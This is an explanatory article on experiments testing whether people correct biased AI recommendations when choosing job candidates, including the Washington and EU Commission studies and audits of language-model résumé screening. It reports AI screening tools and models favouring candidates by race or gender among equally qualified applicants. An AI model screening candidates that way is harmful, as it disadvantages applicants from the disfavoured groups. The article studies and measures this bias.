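# Experiments on how people respond to biased AI recommendations when choosing job candidates

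## Why is a human reviewer expected to catch AI bias in hiring, and how can that be tested?

Employers who receive more job applications than their staff can read often use AI to sort them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that more than 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms. The software gives each candidate an AI recommendation, which may be a score, a grade or a label such as "recommended", and a recruiter or manager then decides whom to interview. Human review, which policy documents also call human oversight or a "human in the loop", means that a person sees the recommendation and can change it before it takes effect. Many employers count on this person to notice when the software is unfair. Between 2023 and 2025, several research teams tested whether people do so by giving participants AI recommendations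 skewed by race, nationality or gender and recording whom they chose.

What a reviewer sees depends on the product. The vendor pymetrics had applicants play short online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. Its models gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 became "recommend". Some of its clients preferred ratings of red, yellow and green, or five tiers. Recruiters who use general chatbots work less formally. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals in late 2025. One asked ChatGPT for a percentage match between a résumé and the job description, another used her office's internal tool as a filter, and several worked from AI summaries of interviews. In principle, the reviewer can disagree with any of these outputs by passing over a highly rated candidate or opening the file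 of a rejected one.

Reviewers have less of that freedom in high-volume hiring. Positions in the pymetrics data received an average of 2,404 applications each, and Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection because nobody can read that many files. Reviewers therefore mostly judge applicants the software has already let through.

Employers still rely on human reviewers. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* cites survey data in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review. Recruiters tend to agree that the decision is theirs. "I'm the deciding factor, right?" one told Surati and colleagues, though another said she did not need to double-check whom her filter removed. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) point out in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* that New York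 City's law on automated hiring tools has a disclosure exemption for firms that use AI alongside human decision-makers, and that firms judge for themselves whether they qualify. In the EU, the AI Act text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to build high-risk systems, including hiring software, so that the people overseeing them can override the output and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that this duty had been postponed and will apply to hiring from 2 December 2027.

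There are decent reasons to trust a human reviewer to catch bias. A person may know things about the job that the software never received, and an employer can hold a person responsible. There is also some direct evidence. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), called the Jobindex study here after the Danish job site that supplied its data, Kaya and Bogers found that recruiters produced candidate lists that were fairer by gender than lists from AI alone, and that more deliberation by the recruiters led to fairer results. But those recruiters searched a CV database unaided, while a reviewer judges candidates whom software has already marked, and people in experiments have followed biased recommendations.

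### Is the software biased?

A biased recommendation favours one group among equally qualified candidates. Nobody knows for certain which real applicants are equally qualified, so US regulators start with a simpler measure, the impact ratio. This is one group's selection rate divided by that of the comparison group, usually the group with the highest rate. If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70. A ratio of 1 means both groups are selected at the same rate. Under the four-fifths rule, a common US test, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination.

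The gap must also be too large to attribute to chance. The gap in the example meets this condition because the standard test for comparing two rates gives a value of about 2.1, above the usual threshold of 1.96. If the employer had selected 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the ratio would still be 0.70, but the test value would be about 1.0, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

In a Stanford-led analysis, Bommasani and colleagues applied this rule to about 4.2 million real applications that pymetrics scored for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all jobs combined, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold. But US guidelines apply to each job separately, and the researchers found adverse impact on Black applicants (a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap)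 in 10.6% of the positions with enough data to test. Those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black candidates. For Asian candidates, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications. Pooling can hide such gaps because positions where a group does well offset those where it does badly.

About 60% of the applicants in these data did not state their race, and the scores came from games, so the rates may not apply to software that reads résumés. More fundamentally, the researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so a low impact ratio shows that outcomes were unequal, but not that the software treated equally good candidates differently.

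Audits of language models avoid this problem by inventing the candidates. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, took about 6,000 real US job postings and wrote pairs of profiles with the same education, work history, age and gender. Only the name differed, suggesting either a Black or a White applicant. They asked 14 models, for 24,024 pairs each, whether to call the candidate for a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, recommended a phone screen 2.12 percentage points more often for White-sounding names. An earlier field experiment, which sent fictitious applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms, had found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction, so human-run hiring is not an unbiased baseline. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and most of these later models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini,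 released in March 2026, showed no gap by race or gender.

The direction of the bias can also depend on what the employer asks for. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models male and female versions of résumés with identical work history, education and skills, and asked for a salary estimate. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by roughly 1% to 3%. Part of that gap came from wording, since the male versions used adjectives like "decisive" and the female versions used adjectives like "empathetic", but for some models the male name, title and pronouns alone raised the estimate.

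A reviewer can't apply a fixed correction, such as raising every woman's score, because the bias varies with the model, its version and the question. Someone who reads a few dozen files is also very unlikely to notice a gap of two or three points.

### What might a reviewer do with a biased recommendation?

Suppose a tool ranks men above equally qualified women. A reviewer may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Wilson and Caliskan link this tendency to a perception that AI decisions are objective. A reviewer with this bias will pick more men than she would have picked alone, and would pick more women if the tool favored women, largely regardless of her own views about men and women.

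The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, which means discounting a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey used the term in the title of a 2015 paper about people who avoid algorithms after seeing them err. If a reviewer discounts the tool's advice, its bias should do little damage, because her choices will stay close to what they would have been without it. But any prejudice of her own will also remain, and she will lose the benefit of good advice. That benefit can be considerable. In *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen by résumé screening.

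Selective adherence means following a machine's advice more when it agrees with one's own stereotypes or preferences. For example, a reviewer who prefers men accepts the tool's recommendations of men but questions its recommendations of women. This is probably the worst case for human review, because the reviewer does override the tool, but on the wrong recommendations. Studies can also easily miss it. If half the participants prefer men and half prefer women, their selective choices can cancel out, and the group as a whole will appear unaffected by the AI. To detect the pattern, researchers have to measure each participant's preferences, or bias the tool in both directions and compare the responses.

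### How do the experiments work?

In these experiments, researchers create matched candidates who are equally qualified, so that a preference between them reveals bias. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to audit software and formalizes it. The paper divides everything on a résumé into attributes that are relevant to the job, such as required skills, and irrelevant ones, such as the applicant's name. Two candidates with identical relevant attributes count as equally qualified, and a valid judge should be indifferent between them. If the judge has to pick one anyway, each group should win about half the time over many pairs. If women lose 70 of 100 pairs to matched men, something other than qualifications is driving the choices, though a single loss proves nothing.

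To make such a pair, Castleman and colleagues copy a résumé, reword it without changing the qualifications, and give each version a different signal of race and gender. The signal may be a name or something more explicit, such as an award from a professional association for Black or for White members.

Matching candidates also avoids a problem that makes automation bias hard to establish in law. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that showing a machine unduly influenced a reviewer requires some idea of the unbiased outcome, and in hiring that outcome is often unsettled. Researchers who match the candidates define the unbiased outcome before the experiment begins.

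In the full version of the design, researchers assign participants at random to groups that judge comparable candidates under different conditions:

| Group | What participants see | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Candidates, with no AI recommendation | The preferences people bring with them |
| Neutral or fair AI | Candidates, with recommendations meant to favour no group | The effect of having any recommendation at all |
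| Biased AI | Candidates, with recommendations that favour one group | The effect of the bias |

Without the neutral group, a researcher could mistake a general effect of AI advice, such as hastier reading, for an effect of biased advice. But "fair" can mean different things. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment (the Commission study) in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) explains that the researchers trained a "fair" AI by leaving protected characteristics such as gender and nationality out of its data, and an "unfair" one for comparison. Leaving those characteristics out does not guarantee balanced recommendations, because other details can stand in for them. The pymetrics games also contained no overt demographic information, yet the results were unequal.

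Instead of testing a real tool, researchers can simulate one and decide themselves which candidates it will appear to recommend. The Washington study, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), did this with 528 participants and set the simulated bias to approximate estimates from real systems. Simulation lets researchers fix the direction and strength of the bias and hold everything else constant. A real tool would mix good advice with bad, so a participant who followed it might simply be right. Its bias might also vanish with the next update, and if the bias were only a two-point gap, an experiment with a few hundred people could not detect any response to it. Vendors also rarely open their products to outsiders, and even Bommasani and colleagues, who had millions of pymetrics scores, could not see how hiring managers used them. Simulation is less realistic, though, because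 participants have no history with the tool and no real applicant loses a job.

Experiments can measure both whether people follow the AI, meaning they choose the candidate it recommends, and whether they choose unfairly, meaning they favour one group among matched candidates. Someone can accept every recommendation from a balanced tool and choose fairly, or ignore the tool and still choose unfairly by picking men out of habit. Raw agreement also exaggerates the AI's influence, because someone who chooses between two candidates by tossing a coin will agree with the tool half the time.

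Suppose people in the baseline group choose the man in 50 of 100 matched pairs, and a biased tool recommends the man in 90. If people who see the tool's recommendations choose the man in 80 pairs, the tool has shifted 30 choices. This transfer of bias from an AI to its user's choices is called bias propagation. If the baseline group had instead chosen the man in 75 pairs, the same result of 80 would mean that the tool added only 5, and most of the unfairness would have come from the people. The women's impact ratio is 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25 in both cases, so it doesn't show how much of the bias came from the tool. The ratio is also a strict measure for paired choices, because every choice of a man is also a rejection of a woman, and a split of 56 to 44 is enough to put it below 0.8.

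## What happened when people screened résumés beside a racially biased AI?

In the Washington study, Wilson and colleagues asked people to choose job candidates with recommendations from an AI that favored candidates by race. Without the AI, participants treated White and non-White candidates almost equally when filling well-paid jobs. About 90% of selections had a White majority when the AI recommended only White candidates, and about 91% had a non-White majority when it recommended only non-White candidates. These percentages measure how often most of the chosen candidates came from the group the AI recommended, which is narrower than the claim in many reports of the study that people follow biased AI 90% of the time.

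### What was the task?

The researchers recruited 575 US residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and got usable data from 528. Participants were 39 years old on average, and about 70% were White. Each earned $8.65 for roughly 25 minutes.

Each participant made four hiring decisions. For each one, they had four minutes to read a job description and five men's résumés and choose three of the men to interview. Four of the men were about equally qualified. Two of these were White, and the other two were from a single group, either Black, Asian or Hispanic, which stayed the same across a participant's four decisions. The fifth man was from a racial group other than the two being compared, and he was unqualified because his work history was in a different occupation. Including him made it harder to guess that the study was about race. It also let the researchers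 check whether participants were paying attention, and they discarded any decision that selected him.

In each decision that counted toward the results, participants chose three of four qualified men, two White and two non-White. They had to choose more candidates from one group than the other, so the researchers measured how often each group had the majority across many decisions.

The study covered eight high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, that paid about $110,000 to $135,000 a year, and eight low-status jobs, such as housekeeper and usher, that paid $30,000 to $35,000. Each participant saw only one kind. Americans tend to associate White people with high-status work, so the two kinds of job let the researchers compare an AI that fits the stereotype with one that reverses it.

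To match the candidates, the researchers had ChatGPT-4o write eight work histories for each job. Forty people then rated how qualified these looked, and the researchers kept the four with the most similar ratings. The match was good for most jobs, but the four home health aides still differed considerably. Each history received only about five ratings. Names such as Gary O'Brien and roles such as treasurer of the Asian Student Union signalled race. White candidates belonged to groups with no race in the title.

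A green check beside a candidate meant that the AI recommended an interview, and a red cross meant that it did not. The first decision came without any recommendations. The other three came with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations, in random order:

- The neutral AI recommended one White and one non-White candidate.
- The moderately biased AI leaned towards one group at rates taken from real language models.
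- The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

The moderate and severe versions each came in two forms, which the researchers called congruent (with the stereotype) and incongruent (against it). Each participant saw either the two congruent forms or the two incongruent ones. These four versions, the neutral AI and the decision without AI make six conditions.

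In the instructions, which did not mention bias, the researchers told participants they wanted to know which AI tools behave most like human decision-makers and whether such tools make hiring more efficient.

### How realistic was the "moderate" bias?

The moderate rates are based on an audit by Wilson and Caliskan (2024), *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They tested three embedding models, which convert texts into long lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar content. Software can use these numbers to rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. Wilson and Caliskan put different first names on the same résumés and checked which names ranked highest. The models significantly favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of tests and female-associated names in only 11.1%.

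For the experiment with people, Wilson and colleagues needed to know the size of the bias, and the 85.1% figure gives only the share of tests that showed one. They combined their own work histories with names and memberships from all four racial groups to make 16,384 résumés, ranked these with the same three models, and took the top 10% for each job. When White candidates were compared with one other group at a time, they held on average 73.7% of these top places for high-status jobs and 76.5% for low-status jobs. An unbiased ranking would have given them about 50%. The moderately biased AI recommended White candidates at these rates, and a version with the opposite bias recommended non-White candidates at the same rates.

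The AI's bias varied widely around these averages. When it compared White and Black candidates for high-status jobs, it gave White candidates 69% of its recommendations if the job's workforce resembles the US population, and 98% if it does not. Some participants in the moderate condition therefore saw an AI almost as biased as the severe one.

Ranking also tends to exaggerate small preferences. If hundreds of résumés are nearly identical apart from the name, even a slight effect of the name can decide which ones reach the top 10%. Yes-or-no answers about each candidate tend to exaggerate preferences less. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of pairs. In the other 6% or so, it favoured the White-sounding name 68% of the time, which is not far from the moderate rate. The moderate condition is therefore a fair imitation of software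 that ranks résumés by similarity, but its bias is probably too strong to represent a chatbot that judges them one at a time.

The direction of the bias may also be out of date for some tools. The newer models that Gao and colleagues tested did not significantly favour White-sounding names, although some of the deployed software that Bommasani and colleagues studied disadvantaged Black and Asian applicants. But the Washington study tested bias in both directions, so its results don't depend on which pattern is more common today.

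### Whom did people choose?

The table gives the chance that a selection had a White majority, estimated with a statistical model. It groups the conditions by the race the AI favoured, because the researchers' labels can mislead. For low-status jobs, their "congruent/moderate" AI favoured White candidates, as the real AI models had, while their "congruent/severe" AI favoured non-White candidates, as the stereotype would suggest.

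| AI recommendations | White-majority selections, high-status jobs | White-majority selections, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| Severely favour White candidates | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Moderately favour non-White candidates | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| Severely favour non-White candidates | 9.3% | 13.8% |

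Participants followed the AI whether it favored White or non-White candidates, and for both kinds of job. For high-status jobs, 90.4% of selections were majority White when the AI was severely biased toward White candidates, compared with 9.3% when it was severely biased against them, although participants had read comparable résumés. Wilson and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on whether the non-White candidates were Black, Asian or Hispanic.

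Set against the baseline, these percentages show how far the AI moved people out of the distance it could have moved them. For high-status jobs, White-majority selections could have risen by at most 50.7 points, from 49.3% to 100%. They rose by 41.1 points:

(0.904 − 0.493) ÷ (1 − 0.493) ≈ 0.81

The severe AI thus produced about 81% of the largest possible shift, the same result as if people had accepted both recommended candidates in 81% of decisions and ignored the AI in the rest. It also produced 81% of the possible shift when it favoured non-White candidates for these jobs. For low-status jobs, the figures were 74% when it favoured White candidates and 67% when it favoured non-White candidates.

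These numbers fit automation bias better than selective adherence. The researchers measured participants' stereotypes with questionnaires and an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to reveal automatic associations. On average, participants associated White people with high status. Yet for high-status jobs, they followed the AI as closely when it favoured non-White candidates as when it favoured White ones, and for low-status jobs, they followed it slightly more closely when it contradicted the stereotype. Participants' individual scores on the stereotype measures were also weak predictors of their choices, although the questionnaire answers had some predictive value in one of the paper's supplementary analyses.

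### Did people resist the severe bias more than the moderate one?

In the moderate conditions, participants came very close to the AI's own rates. For high-status jobs, the AI gave 73.7% of its recommendations to White candidates, and 75.0% of participants' selections had a White majority. These percentages measure different things, but they can be compared because a participant who follows the AI completely should select a White majority about 73.7% of the time. Suppose the AI recommends two men each time, and the participant accepts both and picks the third at random. If both recommended men are White, the selection always has a White majority. If only one is White, it has a White majority half the time, and if neither is, it never does. Over many decisions, the participant's rate of White-majority selections will equal the share of recommendations that went to White candidates.

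Under severe bias, people who always followed the AI would have reached 100%, but participants reached 90.4%. This gap was statistically significant, while the gaps in the moderate conditions were not. According to a University of Washington press release on the study, people may have recognised the severe bias, but not strongly enough to cancel it out. In the same release, lead author Kyra Wilson said, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases."

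A simpler explanation would be that people ignored the AI in 19% of decisions, whatever it recommended, and followed it completely in the other 81%. Under severe bias, this gives the observed 90.4%. Under moderate bias, it gives 0.81 × 73.7% + 0.19 × 49.3%, or about 69%. The observed figure was 75%, but that estimate is imprecise. If the discarded decisions were spread evenly over the conditions, each moderate figure is based on only about 70 decisions and has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. A constant rate of inattention or independence could therefore account for most of the difference between the moderate and severe conditions.

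In all four moderate conditions, people moved 3 to 7 points further than they would have if they had followed the AI's recommendations at a constant rate. This is weak evidence that they trusted the moderate AI more.

### What does "90% of the time" mean?

According to the paper's abstract, people favoured the AI's preferred group "up to 90% of the time". Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI’s threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, make clear that this figure comes from the severe conditions for high-status jobs. In those conditions, selections had a White majority 90.4% of the time when the AI favoured White candidates, and a non-White majority 90.7% of the time when it favoured non-White candidates.

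With the severe AI, 90.4% of selections were White-majority, and participants accepted about 95% of its recommendations. The AI recommended two men, and participants had to choose three out of four candidates, so at least one recommended man always got through. Both got through in a White-majority selection, and one did in any other, so the share accepted was (1 + 0.904) ÷ 2. This figure overstates the AI's influence, because people who had never seen the AI picked the same candidates about 75% of the time. Participants also could not follow the AI entirely, because at least one of their three choices always had a red cross.

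In each decision, exactly one of the four qualified men missed out. With no AI, that man was non-White in 49.3% of decisions, about as often as expected by chance. When the AI was severely biased towards White candidates, he was non-White in 90.4%.

The impact ratio shows what this means for candidates. Let p be the chance that a selection has a White majority. With probability p, both White candidates get an interview, and otherwise one of the two does. A White candidate's chance of an interview is therefore:

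p × 1 + (1 − p) × ½ = (1 + p) ÷ 2

By the same reasoning, a non-White candidate's chance is (2 − p) ÷ 2. Dividing the second by the first gives the impact ratio for non-White candidates:

(2 − p) ÷ (1 + p)

The next table applies these formulas to the high-status jobs.

| AI recommendations | p | White candidate's chance of an interview | Non-White candidate's chance | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
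| None | 0.493 | 75% | 75% | 1.01 |
| Neutral | 0.488 | 74% | 76% | 1.02 |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 0.750 | 88% | 63% | 0.71 |
| Severely favour White candidates | 0.904 | 95% | 55% | 0.58 |
| Severe, if everyone complied fully | 1.000 | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The severely biased AI cut a non-White candidate's chance of an interview by about 20 percentage points and raised a White candidate's by the same amount. The impact ratios in both biased conditions are below the 0.8 threshold, which happens in this kind of selection process once p exceeds two-thirds. But with a margin of error of 10 points on p, the ratio in the moderate condition could be anywhere from about 0.62 to 0.82, so it may not be below the threshold.

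The impact ratio can't fall below 0.50 here, however biased the AI is, because three of the four qualified men always get through. Real employers usually reject a much larger share of applicants. Suppose there were only one interview slot, 81% of people gave it to a White candidate because the AI recommended one, and the rest chose at random. White candidates would get the slot about 90% of the time, and the impact ratio would be about 0.1. The same willingness to follow an AI can therefore do far more damage when places are scarce, although nobody tested the one-slot case, and people might take more care over a single choice.

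Most retellings leave out these details. The University of Washington release says that in cases of severe bias, people followed "the AI picks around 90% of the time", which is imprecise but refers to the right condition. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, write that participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time "even with moderately biased AI". That is wrong, since participants using the moderately biased AI chose a majority from its preferred group in 70% to 77% of selections. Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI’s Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, writes that the AI changed what reviewers thought a qualified candidate looked like. The experiment can't show that, because it recorded whom participants chose, not how good they thought each candidate was.

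### Did sceptical or experienced participants resist?

After the task, only 8% of participants called the AI's recommendations poor, and 15% called them not important to their decisions. Many of these participants still chose differently than they would have alone. Among those who called the recommendations poor, the chance of a White-majority selection for high-status jobs was 44.6 percentage points lower when the severely biased AI favoured non-White candidates than when there was no AI.

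Results were more mixed among people who called the recommendations unimportant. Their choices moved by only 4 points on average when the severe bias matched the stereotype, but by 49.3 points when it went against the stereotype. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people who already discount the AI can more easily ignore a familiar kind of bias because it is more obvious.

This is plausible, but the numbers come from very few people. Eight per cent of 528 is about 42 participants, and only about a quarter of them would have seen the AI favour non-White candidates for high-status jobs. The 44.6-point shift may therefore rest on around ten people. The equivalent groups among those who called the AI unimportant would have contained about 20. The researchers describe this part of the analysis as exploratory. Participants also rated the AI's importance at the end, so a person may have called it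 unimportant because she disagreed with it, or because she didn't want to admit relying on it. The results still suggest that an employer should not take a reviewer's word that she ignores the software.

Experience with hiring or managing employees didn't seem to help either. Knowing whether participants reported such experience did not improve the statistical model's predictions of their choices. In a separate check, this experience accounted for 0.5% of the variation that the model explained, compared with 76.7% for the combination of the AI's recommendation and the job's status. Familiarity with the use of AI in hiring also did not help predict choices.

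But the question about experience combined hiring and managing, so someone who had once supervised a few colleagues could truthfully report some experience. Such a rough measure would tend to show only a weak effect even if real expertise matters.

### How solid is the result?

Because the qualified candidates were nearly tied, following the AI did not lower the quality of the candidates chosen. A participant with no preference still had to leave one man out, and could reasonably use the AI's red cross to decide which. The experiment therefore shows that people let a biased AI break ties, but it gives little evidence about whether they would choose a weaker White candidate over a stronger Black one.

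Wilson and colleagues always put the decision without AI first so that earlier recommendations could not influence it, but this means the baseline also differs from the other conditions in its timing. By the second or third decision, participants may have been tired or bored, and more willing to take a shortcut. The neutral condition only partly checks for this. Later decisions in that condition did not drift towards one race, at least for high-status jobs, but someone who follows a neutral AI completely will also end up with a White majority about half the time. The comparison between the two severe conditions is more reliable, because both came after the first decision and the researchers assigned people to them at random. The results of these two conditions differed by 81 points for high-status jobs and 71 points for low-status jobs. Tiredness may have made people more willing to follow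 the AI, but it can't explain why their choices shifted in opposite directions in the two conditions.

The researchers also discarded a third of the data. Participants made 2,300 decisions, and removing those that included the unqualified candidate left 1,955. They then found that the software had shown the first wave of participants the wrong proportion of recommendations in the neutral and moderate conditions. Dropping these decisions left 1,526. The researchers kept the first wave's decisions from the other conditions because they did not differ significantly from later ones. The error is one reason the moderate estimates are so imprecise, but it affects the severe results less.

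The attention check may have made the AI's influence look somewhat stronger than it would among people who read every résumé, although real companies have careless reviewers too. Someone who picks three of the five men at random will include the unqualified one 60% of the time. Someone who accepts the two recommended men without reading and picks the third at random will include him only a third of the time. The check therefore catches fewer careless people when there is an AI to copy, and these are the people most likely to follow it.

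Wilson and colleagues sometimes treat a non-significant difference as proof of equality. They describe "very close adherence" in the neutral and moderate conditions because participants' rates did not differ significantly from the AI's. But a real difference can fail to reach significance when there is too little data. For high-status jobs, 48.8% of selections had a White majority with the neutral AI and 25.0% with the AI that moderately favoured non-White candidates. That gap of almost 24 points was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The moderate results are consistent with people copying the AI exactly, but also with people falling several points short of it.

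The same caution applies to the claim that people were unbiased without AI. This looks right for high-status jobs. For low-status jobs, only 41.4% of selections had a White majority, which gives White candidates an impact ratio of about 0.89. By a rough calculation from the paper's regression output, 41.4% is about 2.4 standard errors below an even split, which would be significant in an ordinary test. Participants may have mildly preferred non-White candidates for these jobs, perhaps because of the stereotype or because they wanted to appear fair. This doesn't undermine the main finding, because the AI moved people well away from 41.4% in both directions.

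The study's results also don't cover female candidates, since every candidate was a man. The researchers used only men because earlier tests of AI résumé screening had shown larger gaps by race than by gender.

Participants needed only to live in the US, speak fluent English and not have rated the work histories beforehand. They did not have to be recruiters, although HR Dive called them "human recruiters" and Norton put "Recruiters" in the headline. Professional recruiters may be more alert to discrimination, since it can expose their employer to a lawsuit, or they may be in more of a hurry. Participants also had no stake in the outcome, because they would never work with the people they chose.

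## Do HR professionals correct an AI that favours men?

The Commission study tested 1,411 professionals who worked in human resources (HR) or banking, and the researchers paid them according to how well their chosen applicants performed. When the AI favoured men, the professionals mostly ignored it, but they ignored a "fair" AI just as often. Without AI, they slightly favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the AI that favoured men, at least the male participants favoured men.

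Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran the experiment in Italy and Germany in 2023. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) gives the full account, and a 2024 conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, presents the main results. The two publications differ on how much the biased AI turned people against women.

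### Who were the applicants, and what did the AI learn from them?

Gaudeul and colleagues used real people as applicants and built a working AI, because experimental economists generally think researchers should not deceive participants. In February 2023, they had 528 adults in the two countries do two short tasks. In the first, which stood in for a job, people had five minutes to solve as many sums like 2 + 4 + 3 + 7 as they could. They solved 61 on average. In the second, which stood in for a loan, 100 borrowed points would grow to 300, and people chose how much of the 300 to give back. They gave back 108 on average.

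The researchers used these results to train four models, a fair one and a "generic" one each for hiring and lending. Each model predicted whether an applicant would score in the top 30%. The fair models used age, education, income and an interview score, which in fact summarised a short questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The generic models also used gender and nationality. The researchers had first tried to achieve fairness by giving some people's data more weight in training, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time, so they removed both from the fair models.

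This lowered accuracy from about 91% for the generic hiring model to about 85% for the fair one. (A model that rejected everyone would be 70% accurate.) Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers didn't test the models on a separate group of people. The professionals also chose among the same 528 applicants who had supplied the training data.

The generic hiring model weighted gender as heavily as education and favoured men. It also favoured Germans, but gave nationality little weight. It was trained on actual scores, so men in this sample had presumably solved more sums than otherwise similar women. An employer who earned money for each sum could therefore earn more by following a discriminatory AI. In the Washington study, the candidates were matched, so following the AI brought no such gain.

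### What did the professionals see?

In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited professionals from commercial survey panels. They excluded about a third of the people who started because they failed questions about the rules. Of those who remained, 94% had a university education and 44% had more than five years' experience in their field. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups:

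| | HR | Banking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 235 | 225 | 460 |
| Fair AI | 235 | 239 | 474 |
| Generic AI | 236 | 241 | 477 |

Participants first said how much six characteristics mattered to them (gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score) and which type of applicant they favoured. They then saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. Most pairs differed in either gender or nationality. HR participants earned 4 points for every sum that one of their chosen applicants had solved, minus a wage of 100 points. At €4.30 per 100 points, they earned about €6 on average. Banking participants earned whatever one of their chosen borrowers had paid back.

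The AI gave each applicant an overall grade, from −− to ++, and a separate grade for each characteristic. In an example from the conference paper, a man has ++ beside his gender and a woman has −− beside hers. Participants also saw a table of the AI's priorities. For the generic hiring model, the table listed gender as highly important and "male" as the preferred type.

The researchers told participants in this group that the AI included gender and nationality in its grades, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate. A reviewer at work would rarely get such a clear warning. The researchers told the fair group that their AI minimised the impact of gender and nationality. Both groups then answered questions about whether their AI discriminated and whether they had to follow it.

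The warning had little visible effect on participants' opinion of the AI. Afterwards, those who had used the generic AI rated it no less fair than the other group rated the fair AI. On average, HR participants rated the AI's fairness at about 3 out of 4, and banking participants rated it at about 2.7.

### How closely did they follow the AI?

Even when two applicants' overall grades were two steps apart, the widest gap in the experiment, participants chose the one with the better grade only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues had predicted that people would follow the fair AI more than the discriminatory one, but found no difference.

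Much of that agreement is due to chance. Suppose people accept the AI's advice in a share c of their decisions, and agree with it half the time in the rest:

c + (1 − c) × 0.5 = 0.55, so c = 0.10

They chose as if they had accepted the advice in one decision out of ten. The same kind of calculation gave about 81% for the severely biased AI and high-status jobs in the Washington study. The true share may be lower than 10%, because participants and the AI sometimes favoured the same qualities, such as a good interview score, and would then have agreed more than half the time even without the advice. But the AI did have some influence, because the overall grade still helped to predict choices after the researchers accounted for the applicants' characteristics.

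### What happened to women's chances?

Without AI, participants choosing between a woman and a man picked the woman about 54% of the time, after adjusting for the candidates' other characteristics. Men's impact ratio was therefore about 0.46 ÷ 0.54 = 0.85. The preference for women came from HR participants. Those in banking showed no clear gender preference, so the figure for HR alone was presumably higher than 54%. Both male and female participants favoured women.

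On average, HR participants had stated a preference for male applicants beforehand, while banking participants had leaned towards women. From these statements, a researcher would have expected HR to be the profession that favoured men.

With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the generic AI's effect differently in their two publications. In the conference paper, they write that discrimination against men changed into discrimination against women. In the body of the full report, they write that bias against men was lower with either AI, and call the generic AI's gender grades "only marginally influential". There, they report the reversal among male participants and a weaker effect on female participants. The report's summary repeats the stronger claim from the conference paper. These results combine HR and banking.

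The safest reading is that female applicants lost their advantage with either AI, and that men who used the generic AI favoured male applicants. The generic AI's bias explains only part of the change, since the fair AI also removed the preference for women, even though it did not grade gender.

It isn't obvious why the fair AI had this effect. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest that it countered the existing preference because it ignored gender. But if people followed it in only 10% of decisions, women's lead of 4.2 points over an even split should have shrunk to about 3.8 points, not to zero. Perhaps the instructions, which mentioned protected characteristics, reminded people not to choose by gender.

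The preference may also have disappeared partly by chance. The 4.2-point lead was significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, so its standard error was between about 1.6 and 2.1 points. If the lead fell to zero in another group of the same size, the change would be 1.4 to 1.8 times its standard error, which is below the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

### How can an AI that people mostly ignore reverse the outcome?

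The preference for women was small, so it would take little to cancel it. Imagine 100 choices between a woman and a man who are otherwise alike. Without AI, the woman wins 54.2 of them. Now suppose the AI recommends the man every time, and people accept its advice in 10 of the 100 choices. In the other 90 they choose as before:

0.90 × 54.2 = 48.8

Women have gone from slightly ahead to slightly behind. In this example, they fall below half once people accept the advice in about 8 choices out of 100. A real AI would sometimes recommend the woman. If it did so in 10 of the 100 pairs, women would be chosen in 49.8, or almost half.

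The 90 choices in which people ignored the AI do not offset its influence, because people would have made the same choices without it. To correct the bias, participants would have had to notice that the AI was marking women down and then favour women more than they would have done alone.

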